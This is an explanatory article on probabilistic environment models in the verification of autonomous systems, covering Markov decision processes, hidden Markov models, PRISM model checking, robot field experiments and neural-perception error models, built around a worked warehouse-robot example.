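# Probabilistic models of uncertain environments in the verification of autonomous systems

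## What an environment model does in verification

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that choose their own actions with little human intervention, such as warehouse robots, self-driving cars, drones and planetary rovers. Before such a system works near people, its developers need evidence that it will behave as they require. Verification is the process that produces this evidence. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) informally describes it as finding out whether a system meets its requirements.

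Leahy and colleagues call a system "autonomous" only if it works in complex surroundings that nobody can fully predict. A robot on an assembly line acts on its own, but they count it as automated because engineers control nearly everything around it and can predict what it will do. Whether an autonomous car stops in time depends on the car, how wet the road is and what the pedestrian does. The verifier therefore needs an *environment model*, a mathematical description of everything outside the system that affects whether it meets its requirement.

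Many environment models contain probabilities, such as the probability that an obstacle appears or that a sensor misses it. *Probabilistic model checking* computes from such a model either the exact probability that a stated property holds or bounds on that probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the first algorithms to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to check programs that make random choices. Researchers later applied the technique to robots and vehicles.

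### System, environment and property

A verification problem usually has three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of the environment and a property φ (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). The verification tool returns "yes" if S satisfies φ when running in E, and "no" otherwise. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates φ.

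Take a warehouse robot that has to cross an aisle where forklifts drive. In any given minute the aisle is either quiet or busy. If the robot crosses, there is some chance of a conflict, meaning that the robot and a forklift need the same stretch of floor at the same moment. The robot also carries a sensor that reports traffic, not always correctly. The numbers are illustrative:

| Aisle | Chance of switching to the other condition in the next minute | Chance that a crossing causes a conflict | Chance that the sensor reports traffic |
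|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Busy | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.7 |

The table is E. The requirement φ is that the probability of a conflict be at most 0.003 per crossing.

In the long run, moves into the busy condition must balance moves out of it. If *b* is the share of minutes in which the aisle is busy, then 0.1 × (1 − *b*) = 0.2 × *b*, so *b* is one third. A robot that crosses at an arbitrary moment without looking therefore has a conflict with probability 2/3 × 0.001 + 1/3 × 0.02, or about 0.0073. That is more than twice the limit, so the answer is no. A robot with a perfect sensor that crossed only when the aisle was quiet would have a conflict with probability 0.001, and the answer would be yes. A robot that relies on the imperfect sensor falls between the two.

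Both answers depend entirely on the table. Suppose that crossing the quiet aisle in the actual warehouse causes a conflict with probability 0.004. The careful robot then breaks its requirement, even though the proof is correct for the values in the table.

### What a proof leaves open

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) illustrated this point with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat did not believe the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. According to Smith, the program worked correctly under its own model. The designers had left the moon out of that model, so a proof of the program would have left it out too.

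Smith's general argument is that a correctness proof shows that a program agrees with its specification, both of which rely on the same model of the world. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since no step of the proof concerns the relation between the model and the world. He extended the objection to simulation, because a simulator also runs on a model.

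There is some evidence from ordinary software of how much trouble this causes in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems whose developers had machine-checked proofs for them. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, and the other five were in the specifications and the verification tools. One system assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose messages, and a single lost message could keep users from ever seeing an update. In more than eight months of searching, the team found no bug in the verified protocols themselves. Three research prototypes are a small sample, as Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern fits Smith's argument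 well, because the bugs were in parts that the proofs assumed to be correct.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that program verification is impossible in principle, because a proof concerns an abstract object while a program runs on a physical machine. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) replies that physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models, and that their predictions are good enough to land people on the moon. In his view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks that a proof makes testing unnecessary. Every simplifying assumption needs attention, though not always a proof. For example, the developers of seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel, still test the code that their proof assumes is correct.

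There is also evidence that a crude model can be useful. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites a comparison by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who used a low-fidelity simulation to reproduce 32 of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. This weakens Smith's point about simulators, though perhaps not by much, since reproducing a known fault is easier than finding it beforehand.

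Even if E is wrong, a proof that relies on it narrows down the possible causes of a failure. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) points out that any successful attack on a system proved secure has to contradict at least one hypothesis of the proof. Similarly, if a verified robot's true conflict probability in the aisle is above 0.003, then some entry in the table is wrong, the aisle does not work the way the table supposes, or the model of the robot is at fault. An investigator can work through these possibilities if someone wrote the hypotheses down, but *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) notes that engineers rarely document such assumptions in full.

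### Verification and validation

Engineers call the check against the world "validation". In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that it serves its intended purpose in its intended environment. Luckcuck quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal distinction between verifying that one is building the product right and validating that one is building the right product.

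In the aisle example, verification means computing 0.001 and comparing it with 0.003. Validation would include asking whether 0.003 is low enough for the people who drive the forklifts and whether the robot does its job in the real building.

Environment models also need validation. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) describes this as assessing whether a physical quantity lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction, where the model's intended use sets the tolerance. No single standard of accuracy therefore applies to every environment model. If a model predicts a conflict probability of 0.001 against a limit of 0.003, an error of 0.001 still leaves the true probability below the limit. If it predicts 0.0025, the same error could put the true probability above the limit. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues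 (2023) regard achieving agreement between the formal model and engineers' earlier design assumptions as the largest barrier to certifying a system.

### Chance and ignorance

An environment model can be uncertain in two ways. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is chance in the environment, such as the 0.1 probability that the quiet aisle turns busy in the next minute. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the modeller's lack of knowledge, for example about whether 0.1 is the right figure.

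Suppose the modeller estimates the 0.1 by watching the aisle. The estimate has a standard error of 0.03 after 100 quiet minutes and 0.003 after 10,000. More watching reduces the modeller's ignorance but leaves the aisle as changeable as before. Model data can also become outdated, and *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey, classes the resulting mismatch as epistemic.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as missing knowledge depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss, which people normally treat as pure chance. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than by guessing, and the uncertainty would then be epistemic. Forklift traffic likewise looks random to the robot's designers, but the dispatcher who has the delivery schedule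 may know exactly when the next forklift will come, so a modeller who treats traffic as chance is choosing to leave the schedule out.

The table may also leave out a condition entirely. For example, the aisle may have a third condition, such as a cleaning machine at night, that nobody thought to include. Leahy and colleagues use the term "unknown unknowns" for aspects of the environment that a designer does not know about and therefore cannot model. Such an omission is an instance of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the form of a model and the process it describes, and collecting more data for the existing entries will not correct it.

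### Four kinds of model

The probabilistic models in common use differ in whether an agent acts in them and whether the state is visible.

- A *Markov chain* is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the next state depends only on the present one. Example: the aisle by itself, quiet or busy from minute to minute.
- A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a Markov chain in which an agent's choice of action selects the transition probabilities. Example: each minute the robot sees the condition of the aisle and either waits or crosses.
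- A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is a Markov chain whose state nobody can see directly and which an observer must infer from noisy observations. Example: the aisle as it appears through a record of the sensor's reports.
- A *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent sees only through noisy observations. Example: the robot decides whether to cross with nothing but the sensor to go on.

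Requiring the next state to depend only on the present one is a strong condition. In this chain, an aisle that has been busy for an hour is exactly as likely to clear in the next minute as one that just became busy.

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) formally defines an MDP as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function δ, and labels that mark states as, for instance, "goal" or "hazard". For a state *s* and an available action *a*, δ(*s*, *a*) is a probability distribution over the next state. In the aisle, δ(quiet, wait) assigns probability 0.9 to quiet and 0.1 to busy, while δ(quiet, cross) assigns 0.001 to conflict and 0.999 to a safe arrival. A *strategy* or *policy* is a rule for choosing each action, possibly based on everything that has happened so far. Once the strategy is fixed, the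 only remaining uncertainty is chance, so every event has a definite probability.

In the HMM and the POMDP, the observer works with a *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given the observations so far. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues order the models from transition systems without probabilities, through MDPs and POMDPs, to POMDPs with uncertain probabilities. They advise engineers to choose the model that suits the application, even if a more expressive one exists.

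### Stating the requirement

The property φ also needs an exact form, so verifiers write it in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Two of its operators, G ("always") and F ("eventually"), are enough for most safety requirements.

The simplest safety requirement is never to reach a collision, written G ¬collision, where ¬ means "not". A system meets it only if no possible run ends in a collision, however improbable that run is. In the aisle example, a conflict counts as a collision. Even the quiet aisle has a 0.001 chance of conflict, so no robot that ever crosses can meet this requirement.

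The probabilistic version limits how likely the bad event may be. A requirement that the probability of a collision be at most *p* is written P≤*p* [F collision], and the requirement in the aisle is P≤0.003 [F conflict] for a single crossing. The property should state the time span because the chance of a conflict grows with repeated crossings. If each crossing has a conflict probability of exactly 0.003 and the crossings are independent, the chance of at least one conflict passes one half after 231 crossings. Over unlimited operation it approaches certainty, so any limit below 1 on the probability of an eventual conflict would be violated.

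For an MDP, Kwiatkowska and colleagues define verification as checking that the property holds under every strategy, and *synthesis* as finding one strategy under which it holds. Verification fails for the aisle MDP because one available strategy is to cross when the aisle is busy, which leads to a conflict with probability 0.02. Synthesis succeeds because crossing only when the aisle is quiet satisfies the property. Waiting forever would also satisfy it, so a safety requirement usually comes with a *liveness* requirement, which states that something good eventually happens, here that the robot gets across.

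### The choice in 2001

The difficulty of choosing E predates the current generation of robots. In *Modeling Unpredictable or Random Environments*, a short paper for a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Wing (2001) described two traditional ways to handle unpredictable environments and was dissatisfied with both.

One option is to leave the environment open. The engineer sets preconditions on the system's actions and proves the property assuming they hold. In the aisle, the proof might cover only crossings during which no forklift arrives. Wing writes that "all bets are off" when a precondition fails, so the proof does not guarantee the property if a forklift does arrive.

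The other is to add a catch-all "unexpected event" that can happen at any time and sends the system into a fault state. The model then leaves nothing out, but the answer to the verification question is almost always no, because the environment can always produce the unexpected event. Wing called that answer uninteresting. Engineers would like to establish that the system behaves correctly under the normal conditions that are highly likely to hold.

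"Highly likely" is a statement about probability, so she was looking into stochastic models such as MDPs. These can include a thunderstorm that causes a power surge and give it a low probability. When she raised the idea with colleagues, including some who had invented the techniques, they were very sceptical. She wanted to know whether this was because the state spaces were too large, because nobody knew where the probabilities come from, or because the mathematics was inadequate or unwieldy.

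Her complaint about the catch-all has lasted. Sixteen years later, Seshia and colleagues warned that, for a car in city traffic, an environment model that allows more behaviour than the real world does would probably produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless. There has been real progress on size. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10 billion states, though the protocol's regular structure helped, and a city street has less of it. The question about the numbers is still open. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) states that verification results depend strongly on how accurate the Markov model is, especially its transition probabilities.

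There are four positions on that question. The first is to build one probabilistic model, calibrate it on the best data available, and compute the probability of failure from it. The second is to require that the property hold for every model in a set. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for instance, uses interval MDPs, in which each transition probability is known only to lie within a range. The third, which draws on work by Luckcuck and by Seshia and colleagues, is to verify that the system decides correctly given the information it has, without modelling the world in full, and to use a *runtime monitor*, a program that runs alongside the system, to check whether the assumptions still hold. The fourth is to state the requirement as a *behavioural bounding box*, a set of limits on measurable quantities that the system must stay within under stated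 operating conditions. Leahy and colleagues, following the car industry, call these conditions an *operational design domain*.

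## The case for one calibrated probabilistic model

A worst-case analysis, which counts every possible conflict however improbable, rejects any robot that ever crosses the forklift aisle. Measured probabilities distinguish the robot that crosses blindly, which has a conflict in about 0.73% of its crossings, from the one that waits for a quiet aisle, which has a conflict in 0.1%. A designer can use such figures to work out, for example, how good a sensor has to be for the robot to meet its limit of 0.3%. This is the main argument for building one probabilistic model and calibrating it on data.

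Kwiatkowska and colleagues accordingly assign probabilities to whatever the robot cannot control, such as people walking by, noisy sensors, unreliable communication and faulty hardware, and leave only the robot's own choices open. The roboticists Damian Lyons and Ronald Arkin reached a similar view by working on missions that allow a single attempt, such as searching a building for a biological weapon. In *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments* (2017), they and their colleagues object to the common practice of verifying robot software without a model of the environment. Such a proof can show that a robot never commands a velocity that leads to a collision, or that a bomb-disposal robot has cut the power wire, but it cannot show that the first robot never rolls into an obstacle or that the bomb has failed to explode. They also want more than a yes or no, so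 their tool plots the probability of success against the mission's time limit and against its required accuracy.

### From a model to a probability

Kwiatkowska and colleagues develop PRISM, a *model checker* (a program that carries out probabilistic model checking) for Markov chains, MDPs and several related models. The aisle is small enough to work out by hand without it.

The first step is to combine the system and the environment into a single model, called the *product*. Each of its states pairs a condition of the robot with a condition of the aisle. Once the robot has crossed or had a conflict, the traffic no longer matters, so four states are enough: waiting at a quiet aisle, waiting at a busy aisle, across, and conflict.

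The second step is to write one equation per state. Let *y*(quiet) be the highest probability, under any strategy, that a robot waiting at a quiet aisle gets across without a conflict, and define *y*(busy) in the same way. The state "across" has the value 1 and "conflict" has the value 0. The other two values depend on each other:

- *y*(quiet) = max { 0.999, 0.9 × *y*(quiet) + 0.1 × *y*(busy) }
- *y*(busy) = max { 0.98, 0.2 × *y*(quiet) + 0.8 × *y*(busy) }

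In each pair of braces, the first entry is the result of crossing now and the second of waiting another minute. In PRISM's notation the query is Pmax=? [¬conflict U across], where U means "until". The query includes getting across because a robot that waits forever also avoids every conflict.

The third step is to solve the equations. Linear programming works, and so does *policy iteration*, which improves a strategy step by step until it is optimal. Most tools use *value iteration*, which scales better. It starts with both unknowns at 0, computes the right-hand sides, uses the results as the new values of the unknowns, and repeats.

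| Round | *y*(quiet) | *y*(busy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.9800 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9838 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.9868 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.9950 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.9987 |

Both values approach 0.999, so the best strategy has a conflict probability of 0.001 wherever it starts. The same calculation also gives the strategy. Crossing is better than waiting in every round when the aisle is quiet, but when it is busy, waiting is better from the second round on.

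Setting both unknowns to 1 also satisfies the equations, although no robot is certain to cross successfully. Value iteration avoids this false solution because it starts from 0 and converges upward to the smallest solution. It can still give a wrong answer if it stops too early. If the tool stops as soon as no value changes by more than 0.001 in a round, it stops at round 8 and reports 0.9950 for the busy aisle. The implied failure probability of 0.005 is above the limit of 0.003, so the tool would reject a robot that meets its requirement. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point to newer variants of value iteration that guarantee the accuracy of the result.

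A requirement can have several stages, such as visiting the loading bay, then crossing the aisle, then returning to the charger. The model checker translates such a requirement into an automaton that tracks the completed stages, and adds it to the product. The best strategy may then need memory, because the right action depends on the stage as well as the robot's location. In the worst case, the running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the requirement, but only polynomially with the size of the MDP. For simple requirements such as reaching a goal, it grows linearly with the length of the requirement.

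### What the designer learns about the aisle

The careful robot is safer but takes longer. PRISM can compute expected totals as well as probabilities, using numbers attached to states or actions and added up along the way. Here each minute of waiting counts as 1. The mean wait at a busy aisle, *t*, satisfies *t* = 1 + 0.8 × *t*, so *t* is 5 minutes. Some waits are much longer, and a busy aisle has about an 11% chance of staying busy for ten more minutes.

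The chance of at least one conflict in a hundred crossings is about 9.5% if the crossings are careful (1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095) and about 52% for the blind robot. A warehouse manager may care more about these numbers than about the ones in the requirement.

Designers often want to trade one quantity against another, and *multi-objective* model checking computes which combinations are achievable. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show a mobile robot's trade-off among avoiding collisions, reaching the target and saving energy. In the aisle, the careful robot's conflict probability of 0.001 is well within the limit of 0.003. If the robot instead crossed at once on 31% of its arrivals at a busy aisle and waited for quiet on the rest, its average conflict probability would be just under 0.003, and its mean wait over all arrivals would fall from about 1.7 minutes to 1.15. The model gives the designer both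 figures, and a designer might well decide that saving half a minute does not justify nearly tripling the risk.

### Predictions against real robots

All these results follow from the table of probabilities, so the case for a calibrated model depends on whether such models predict what happens in the physical world. Lyons, Arkin and their colleagues tested this on physical robots over several years. In their system, mission designers assemble a program from ready-made behaviours, such as going to a point while avoiding obstacles. A verification module called VIPARS combines the program with models of the robot, its sensors and the building, and derives a rule for how each variable changes in one cycle of sensing and moving.

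VIPARS describes the robot's position as a probability distribution over the floor, whereas PRISM lists separate states. In each cycle, the commanded speed and heading shift the distribution, and errors in the robot's motion widen it. When part of the distribution runs into a wall, VIPARS splits the distribution into a part that is stuck and a part that carries on. The result is a weighted sum of bell curves, or *Gaussian mixture*. VIPARS repeats the update until the probability of success passes a threshold, typically 80%, or time runs out.

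Lyons, Arkin and colleagues measured the motion errors of a four-wheeled robot, the Pioneer 3-AT, in *Verifying Performance for Autonomous Robot Missions with Uncertainty*. They sent it along straight lines of different lengths and recorded where it ended up, and they measured turns in a similar way. They derived normal distributions for the errors from these data, with parameters that depend linearly on the distance or angle.

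In the team's first, simple tests, the robot drove 10 metres, and then drove a two-leg route ten times. In both, its average final position did not differ significantly from the prediction. The team then had the robot drive 40 times past a box that represented the corner of a wall, without using its sensors. VIPARS had predicted that the robot's chance of reaching the goal in time would be below 80%. The measured success rate was close to the predicted rate, with a *z*-score of 0.31, where a value beyond about 2 would have been evidence against the model.

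*Performance Verification for Behavior-based Robot Missions* (Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, 2015) describes a harder mission. The robot drove up a ramp, through a loading dock, along a hallway of about 40 metres and into a room. It had no obstacle avoidance and tracked its position only by adding up its own movements. For the five waypoints, VIPARS gave success probabilities of 0.91, 0.99, 0.81, 0.99 and 0.99, which multiply to about 0.72. The robot reached the room in 28 of 40 runs (70%). Most of the failures occurred near the third waypoint, which had the lowest predicted probability.

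This is a good result, though less conclusive than it looks. With only 40 runs, any prediction between roughly 55% and 82% would have been compatible with the data. The model also contained no walls, while most of the real failures were robots stuck at a corner. VIPARS probably rated the third waypoint low because it lies at the end of the longest leg, where position errors have had the most room to build up. If so, the model correctly predicted where the robots would have trouble but did not represent the cause.

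The 2017 experiments added uncertain surroundings. In one mission, two robots took turns advancing and keeping watch on the way to a simulated biohazard. The environment also contained one to three rubbish bins, whose positions the model specified only as probabilities. The team refined the motion model to cover errors in driving, turning and skidding, and calibrated it for each robot. They ran the mission 100 times and compared predictions with measurements only after obtaining both.

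VIPARS predicted certain failure when the limits on time and final position were strict, certain success when they were generous, and an intermediate probability for limits in between. Its predictions of certain failure or success were off by about 0.01 at most. At the edge of the success region, for example, it predicted a success probability of 1.0 and the robots achieved 0.99. The errors in its intermediate predictions were much larger.

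Two further missions, with 50 runs each, tested a robot that corrected its position estimate by comparing laser readings with a map. Lyons and colleagues modelled this *localisation* in two ways. The simpler version treats the robot's estimate as a mixture of its true position and its raw dead-reckoning position. The weight on dead reckoning starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step, a rate they measured on short trips. The detailed version runs the robot's actual localisation program inside the verification, on a simulated robot placed at the positions the model predicts. The detailed version matched the experiments more closely, but the simpler one was adequate where success was very likely.

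The largest reported error comes from the first of these missions. With a time limit of 415 seconds, VIPARS predicted success with probability 0.18, but the real robot succeeded in 76% of 50 runs. That gap is too large to be due to chance. One possible cause is a small error in the predicted duration, which would change the probability a lot if most runs take nearly the same time. Lyons and colleagues conclude that operators should avoid missions whose time limits fall in the intermediate region.

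That advice makes sense for someone who can relax a time limit or choose another robot. In these experiments, calibrated models reliably separated hopeless missions from safe ones but were much less reliable about the exact probabilities in between. Even an error of 0.01, a good result here, is more than three times the conflict limit in the aisle, so the experiments do not show that a calibrated model could distinguish 0.001 from 0.004.

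The models were still useful for design. In one of the localisation missions, VIPARS predicted that a robot without localisation would always collide. After the designers moved the last waypoints by 15 centimetres, VIPARS predicted that this robot could succeed. The team did not run the revised mission on a real robot.

### Modelling a neural network's mistakes

Many robots use a neural network to interpret camera images. A verifier cannot write down how such a network responds to every image, but can measure how often it is wrong. A *confusion matrix* is a table with one row for each true state and one column for each answer the network can give. Each cell counts how often the network gave that answer in that state. Dividing each cell by its row total gives the probability of that answer in that state. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Formal Verification Techniques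 for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, that these probabilities can go directly into a Markov model, which a tool such as PRISM analyses together with the controller and the vehicle's dynamics.

The aisle robot's sensor is a small case of this. It reports traffic with probability 0.1 when the aisle is quiet and 0.7 when it is busy. Suppose the robot checks once a minute, crosses if the sensor reports nothing and waits otherwise. If *x* is the probability of an eventual conflict, then:

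- *x*(quiet) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × (0.9 × *x*(quiet) + 0.1 × *x*(busy))
- *x*(busy) = 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × (0.2 × *x*(quiet) + 0.8 × *x*(busy))

The solution is about 0.0011 for a quiet start and 0.014 for a busy one, with a weighted average of 0.0054. The robot fails its requirement, and the sensor removes only about a quarter of the blind robot's risk. A better sensor would help most by lowering the 0.3 chance of missing traffic in a busy aisle. The robot could also do better with the same sensor by combining several reports, as hidden Markov models allow.

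*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading deviates. The model divides the distance into five bands and the heading into three. An error occurs when the aircraft drifts more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

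TaxiNet estimated the heading band correctly for 91.25% of the bright images in the dataset but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore made a separate confusion matrix for each lighting condition. For comparison, they also pooled all the images into one matrix, as earlier work had done.

Their second case was a simulated model race car that steers with a laser scanner and a small neural network. They trained the network on 1,000 simulated readings for each state in each kind of track segment and measured its errors on a separate set. The controller drives every segment safely when it knows the car's true state, so all the risk in the model comes from perception. The car fails if it hits the edge of the track or takes too long over a segment.

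| Vehicle | Conditions in order | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Aircraft | bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Aircraft | dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Aircraft | dark, dark | 0.551 |
| Aircraft | pooled, pooled | 0.307 |
| Race car | four straights | 0.00 |
| Race car | four right turns | 0.069 |
| Race car | four left turns | 0.338 |
| Race car | right turn, two straights, left turn | 0.514 |

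Each aircraft condition lasts 20 time steps. The figures are worst cases over all starting distributions in which the vehicle is centred and pointing straight ahead with a probability of about 0.9 or more.

A designer could conclude from the race-car results that the car might be acceptable on a clockwise loop but needs more work before it runs anticlockwise. The results also show the value of analysing the whole route. In the model, one left turn after a right turn and two straights is riskier than four left turns in a row, so adding up a fixed risk for each turn would give the wrong answer.

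The aircraft results show that a single calibrated model can match its data on average and still be wrong in every condition the aircraft meets. The pooled matrix overstates the risk in good light by a factor of ten and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. It treats the light as changing at random from one step to the next, which doesn't happen on a real taxiway. Splitting the data by condition fixes these errors if someone knows which conditions matter and has images from each.

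Mitra and colleagues stress the same dependence on data that represent the system's real operating conditions. They describe a study of a car approaching a pedestrian. The study uses a matrix with separate entries for different distances, because an object detector's accuracy may change with distance. An earlier TaxiNet study computed confidence intervals for the probabilities as well as single values, a step towards models that give ranges for unknown probabilities.

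Watson and colleagues warn readers not to take their error probabilities too literally, because the models are highly simplified. For example, the network's answer in these models depends only on the current lighting and band of positions. In practice, two images taken a moment apart look almost the same, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the next. More images would not remove this error, because it comes from the model's form.

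### State explosion

The product contains a state for every combination of its parts' conditions, so each new part multiplies the number of states. This growth, called *state explosion*, is a long-standing problem for model checkers. A warehouse with 30 aisles, each quiet or busy, has more than a billion traffic conditions before the model includes any robots. Even when solution time is polynomial in the number of states, it can grow exponentially with the number of parts.

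*Abstraction* reduces the number of states by leaving out details or merging similar states. The TaxiNet model is a drastic example, since it replaces the camera, the image and a 24-layer network with a table over 15 combinations of position and heading. The table would be no larger if the network had billions of parameters. But the verifier has to assume that all situations within one state behave alike. For example, the model treats aircraft 2 metres and 4.5 metres to the same side of the centreline as being in the same position.

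*Composition* analyses the parts separately and then combines the results. For each 20-step stretch in one lighting condition, Watson and colleagues compute a summary that lists, for every starting state, the probabilities of an error and of each end state. Multiplying the summaries as matrices gives a result that is exact within the model for any sequence of stretches. The summaries for the aircraft took about 80 seconds to compute and only had to be computed once. PRISM needed about 482 seconds to analyse a single sequence of 64 bright stretches as one large model.

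Watson and colleagues also bound the error probability when the sequence of stretches is not known in advance. Suppose that each stretch, bright or dark, has an error probability of at most ε for every starting distribution in some set, and that, if no error occurs, the distribution at the end of the stretch is also in that set. Then *k* stretches in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. For the straight track segments ε can be 0, so the bound stays at 0 for any length of straight track. For arbitrary mixtures of light and dark on the taxiway, they prove the bound with ε = 0.306. It reaches 0.84 after five stretches, which is too loose to be of much use to a designer. The true worst case is lower, but finding it requires checking the possible sequences.

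Lyons and Arkin designed VIPARS to work without listing states, and its computation per cycle grows linearly with the number of obstacles. However, the number of bell curves in its mixtures grows exponentially with the number of cycles, because every possible encounter with an obstacle splits the distribution again. In the 2017 experiments, VIPARS kept at most ten curves and dropped those with the least weight. Lyons and colleagues name this pruning and imperfect calibration as possible reasons for the gaps between their predictions and the robots' behaviour.

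## Hidden Markov models for conditions the system cannot see

A robot that crosses the aisle as soon as its sensor reports nothing has a conflict in about 0.54% of its crossings, above the limit of 0.3%. It uses only its latest reading, but earlier readings are also informative because an aisle that is quiet or busy tends to stay that way. A hidden Markov model (HMM) lets the robot combine all its readings into a probability that the aisle is busy.

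### From readings to a belief

An HMM consists of a set of hidden states, a set of possible observations and three tables of probabilities. In the notation of Zhang, Hermanns and Jansen (2005), in *Logic and Model Checking for Hidden Markov Models*, these are:

- The *initial distribution* α gives the probability of each state at the start. For a robot that arrives at an arbitrary moment, α(busy) = 1/3 and α(quiet) = 2/3.
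- The *transition matrix* P gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Here P(quiet, busy) = 0.1 and P(busy, quiet) = 0.2.
- The *observation matrix* μ gives the probability of each observation in each state. Here μ(quiet, clear) = 0.9 and μ(busy, clear) = 0.3.

The *forward algorithm* updates the belief about the hidden state in three steps for each new observation *o*:

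1. Predict. Multiply the old belief by the transition matrix to allow for changes since the last reading.
2. Weight. Multiply each state's predicted probability by the probability of *o* in that state.
3. Normalise. Divide by the total, *K*, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

As one formula, the new belief in state *s* is *b*′(*s*) = μ(*s*, *o*) × Σ *b*(*r*) P(*r*, *s*) / *K*, where the sum runs over all states *r*. The first reading needs no prediction, because α already describes the minute in which the robot takes it. Suppose the robot arrives and gets two "clear" readings, one minute apart:

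| Step | Busy | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Initial distribution | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Weight by the first "clear" | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Normalise (*K* = 0.7) | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| Predict one minute ahead | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight by the second "clear" | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Normalise (*K* = 0.78) | 1/13 | 12/13 |

After the first reading, crossing would cause a conflict with probability 6/7 × 0.001 + 1/7 × 0.02, or about 0.0037. That is above the limit, so the robot waits. After the second reading, the probability is about 0.0025, so the robot may cross. It may cross whenever the probability it assigns to the aisle being busy is at most 2/19, or about 0.105.

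If the first reading is "traffic", the belief in a busy aisle jumps to 7/9, and the robot then needs three "clear" readings in a row. For a robot that crosses as soon as the limit allows, the calculation reduces to crossing after two "clear" readings on arrival, or after three in a row if there has been any "traffic" reading. Its average conflict probability is about 0.0026, less than half that of the robot that relies on a single reading from the same sensor. But it waits about 4.1 minutes on average, compared with 0.6 minutes for the single-reading robot and 1.7 minutes for one with a perfect sensor.

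Waiting longer cannot reduce the conflict probability below about 0.0019. Even if every reading is "clear", the belief that the aisle is busy only falls towards 0.049, because a forklift may have arrived since the last reading and the sensor may have missed it. The calculation assumes that, given the aisle's condition, the sensor's errors are independent from minute to minute, which dirt on the lens would violate.

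The product of the values of *K*, 0.7 × 0.78 = 0.546, is the probability that the model produces two "clear" readings in a row. This probability is called the *likelihood* of the readings and measures how well a model fits a recording.

### Learning the tables from recordings

If someone has recorded the true condition of the aisle alongside the sensor's reports, the tables can be estimated by counting. Drusinsky (2012), in *Runtime monitoring and verification of systems with hidden information*, applies this approach to a traffic light. The requirement is that if cars on the main road exceed 42 km/h for more than two minutes while the light is green, the light must turn red within 30 seconds. The monitor receives only the number of cars per second that pass over a sensor in the road, not their speed.

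Because the requirement mentions speed, Drusinsky makes high, medium and low speed the hidden states. In his example, a reading of two to three cars per second has probability 0.47 at high speed, 0.17 at medium and 0.11 at low. He prefers the HMM to calculating speed from the car count and an assumed fixed distance between cars, because that distance changes with speed and because traffic seldom goes from high to low speed without passing through medium.

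Often nobody has recorded the hidden state. The *Baum–Welch* algorithm then estimates all three tables from the observations alone. It starts from a guess and alternates between two steps.

The first step uses the current tables to estimate what the hidden states were. It runs the forward algorithm through the recording and a matching *backward algorithm* from the end to the beginning, so that each estimate uses later readings as well as earlier ones. The first "clear" reading alone leaves a probability of 1/7 that the aisle was busy in the first minute. The second "clear" reading reduces that probability to 1/13, since a busy aisle would probably still have been busy a minute later. This step also estimates the probability of each possible transition between neighbouring minutes.

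The second step treats these probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates the tables from them. Suppose the estimates add up to 400 busy minutes, of which 280 carry a "traffic" report. The new probability of a "traffic" report in a busy aisle is then 280/400, or 0.7. The algorithm repeats both steps with the new tables until they hardly change.

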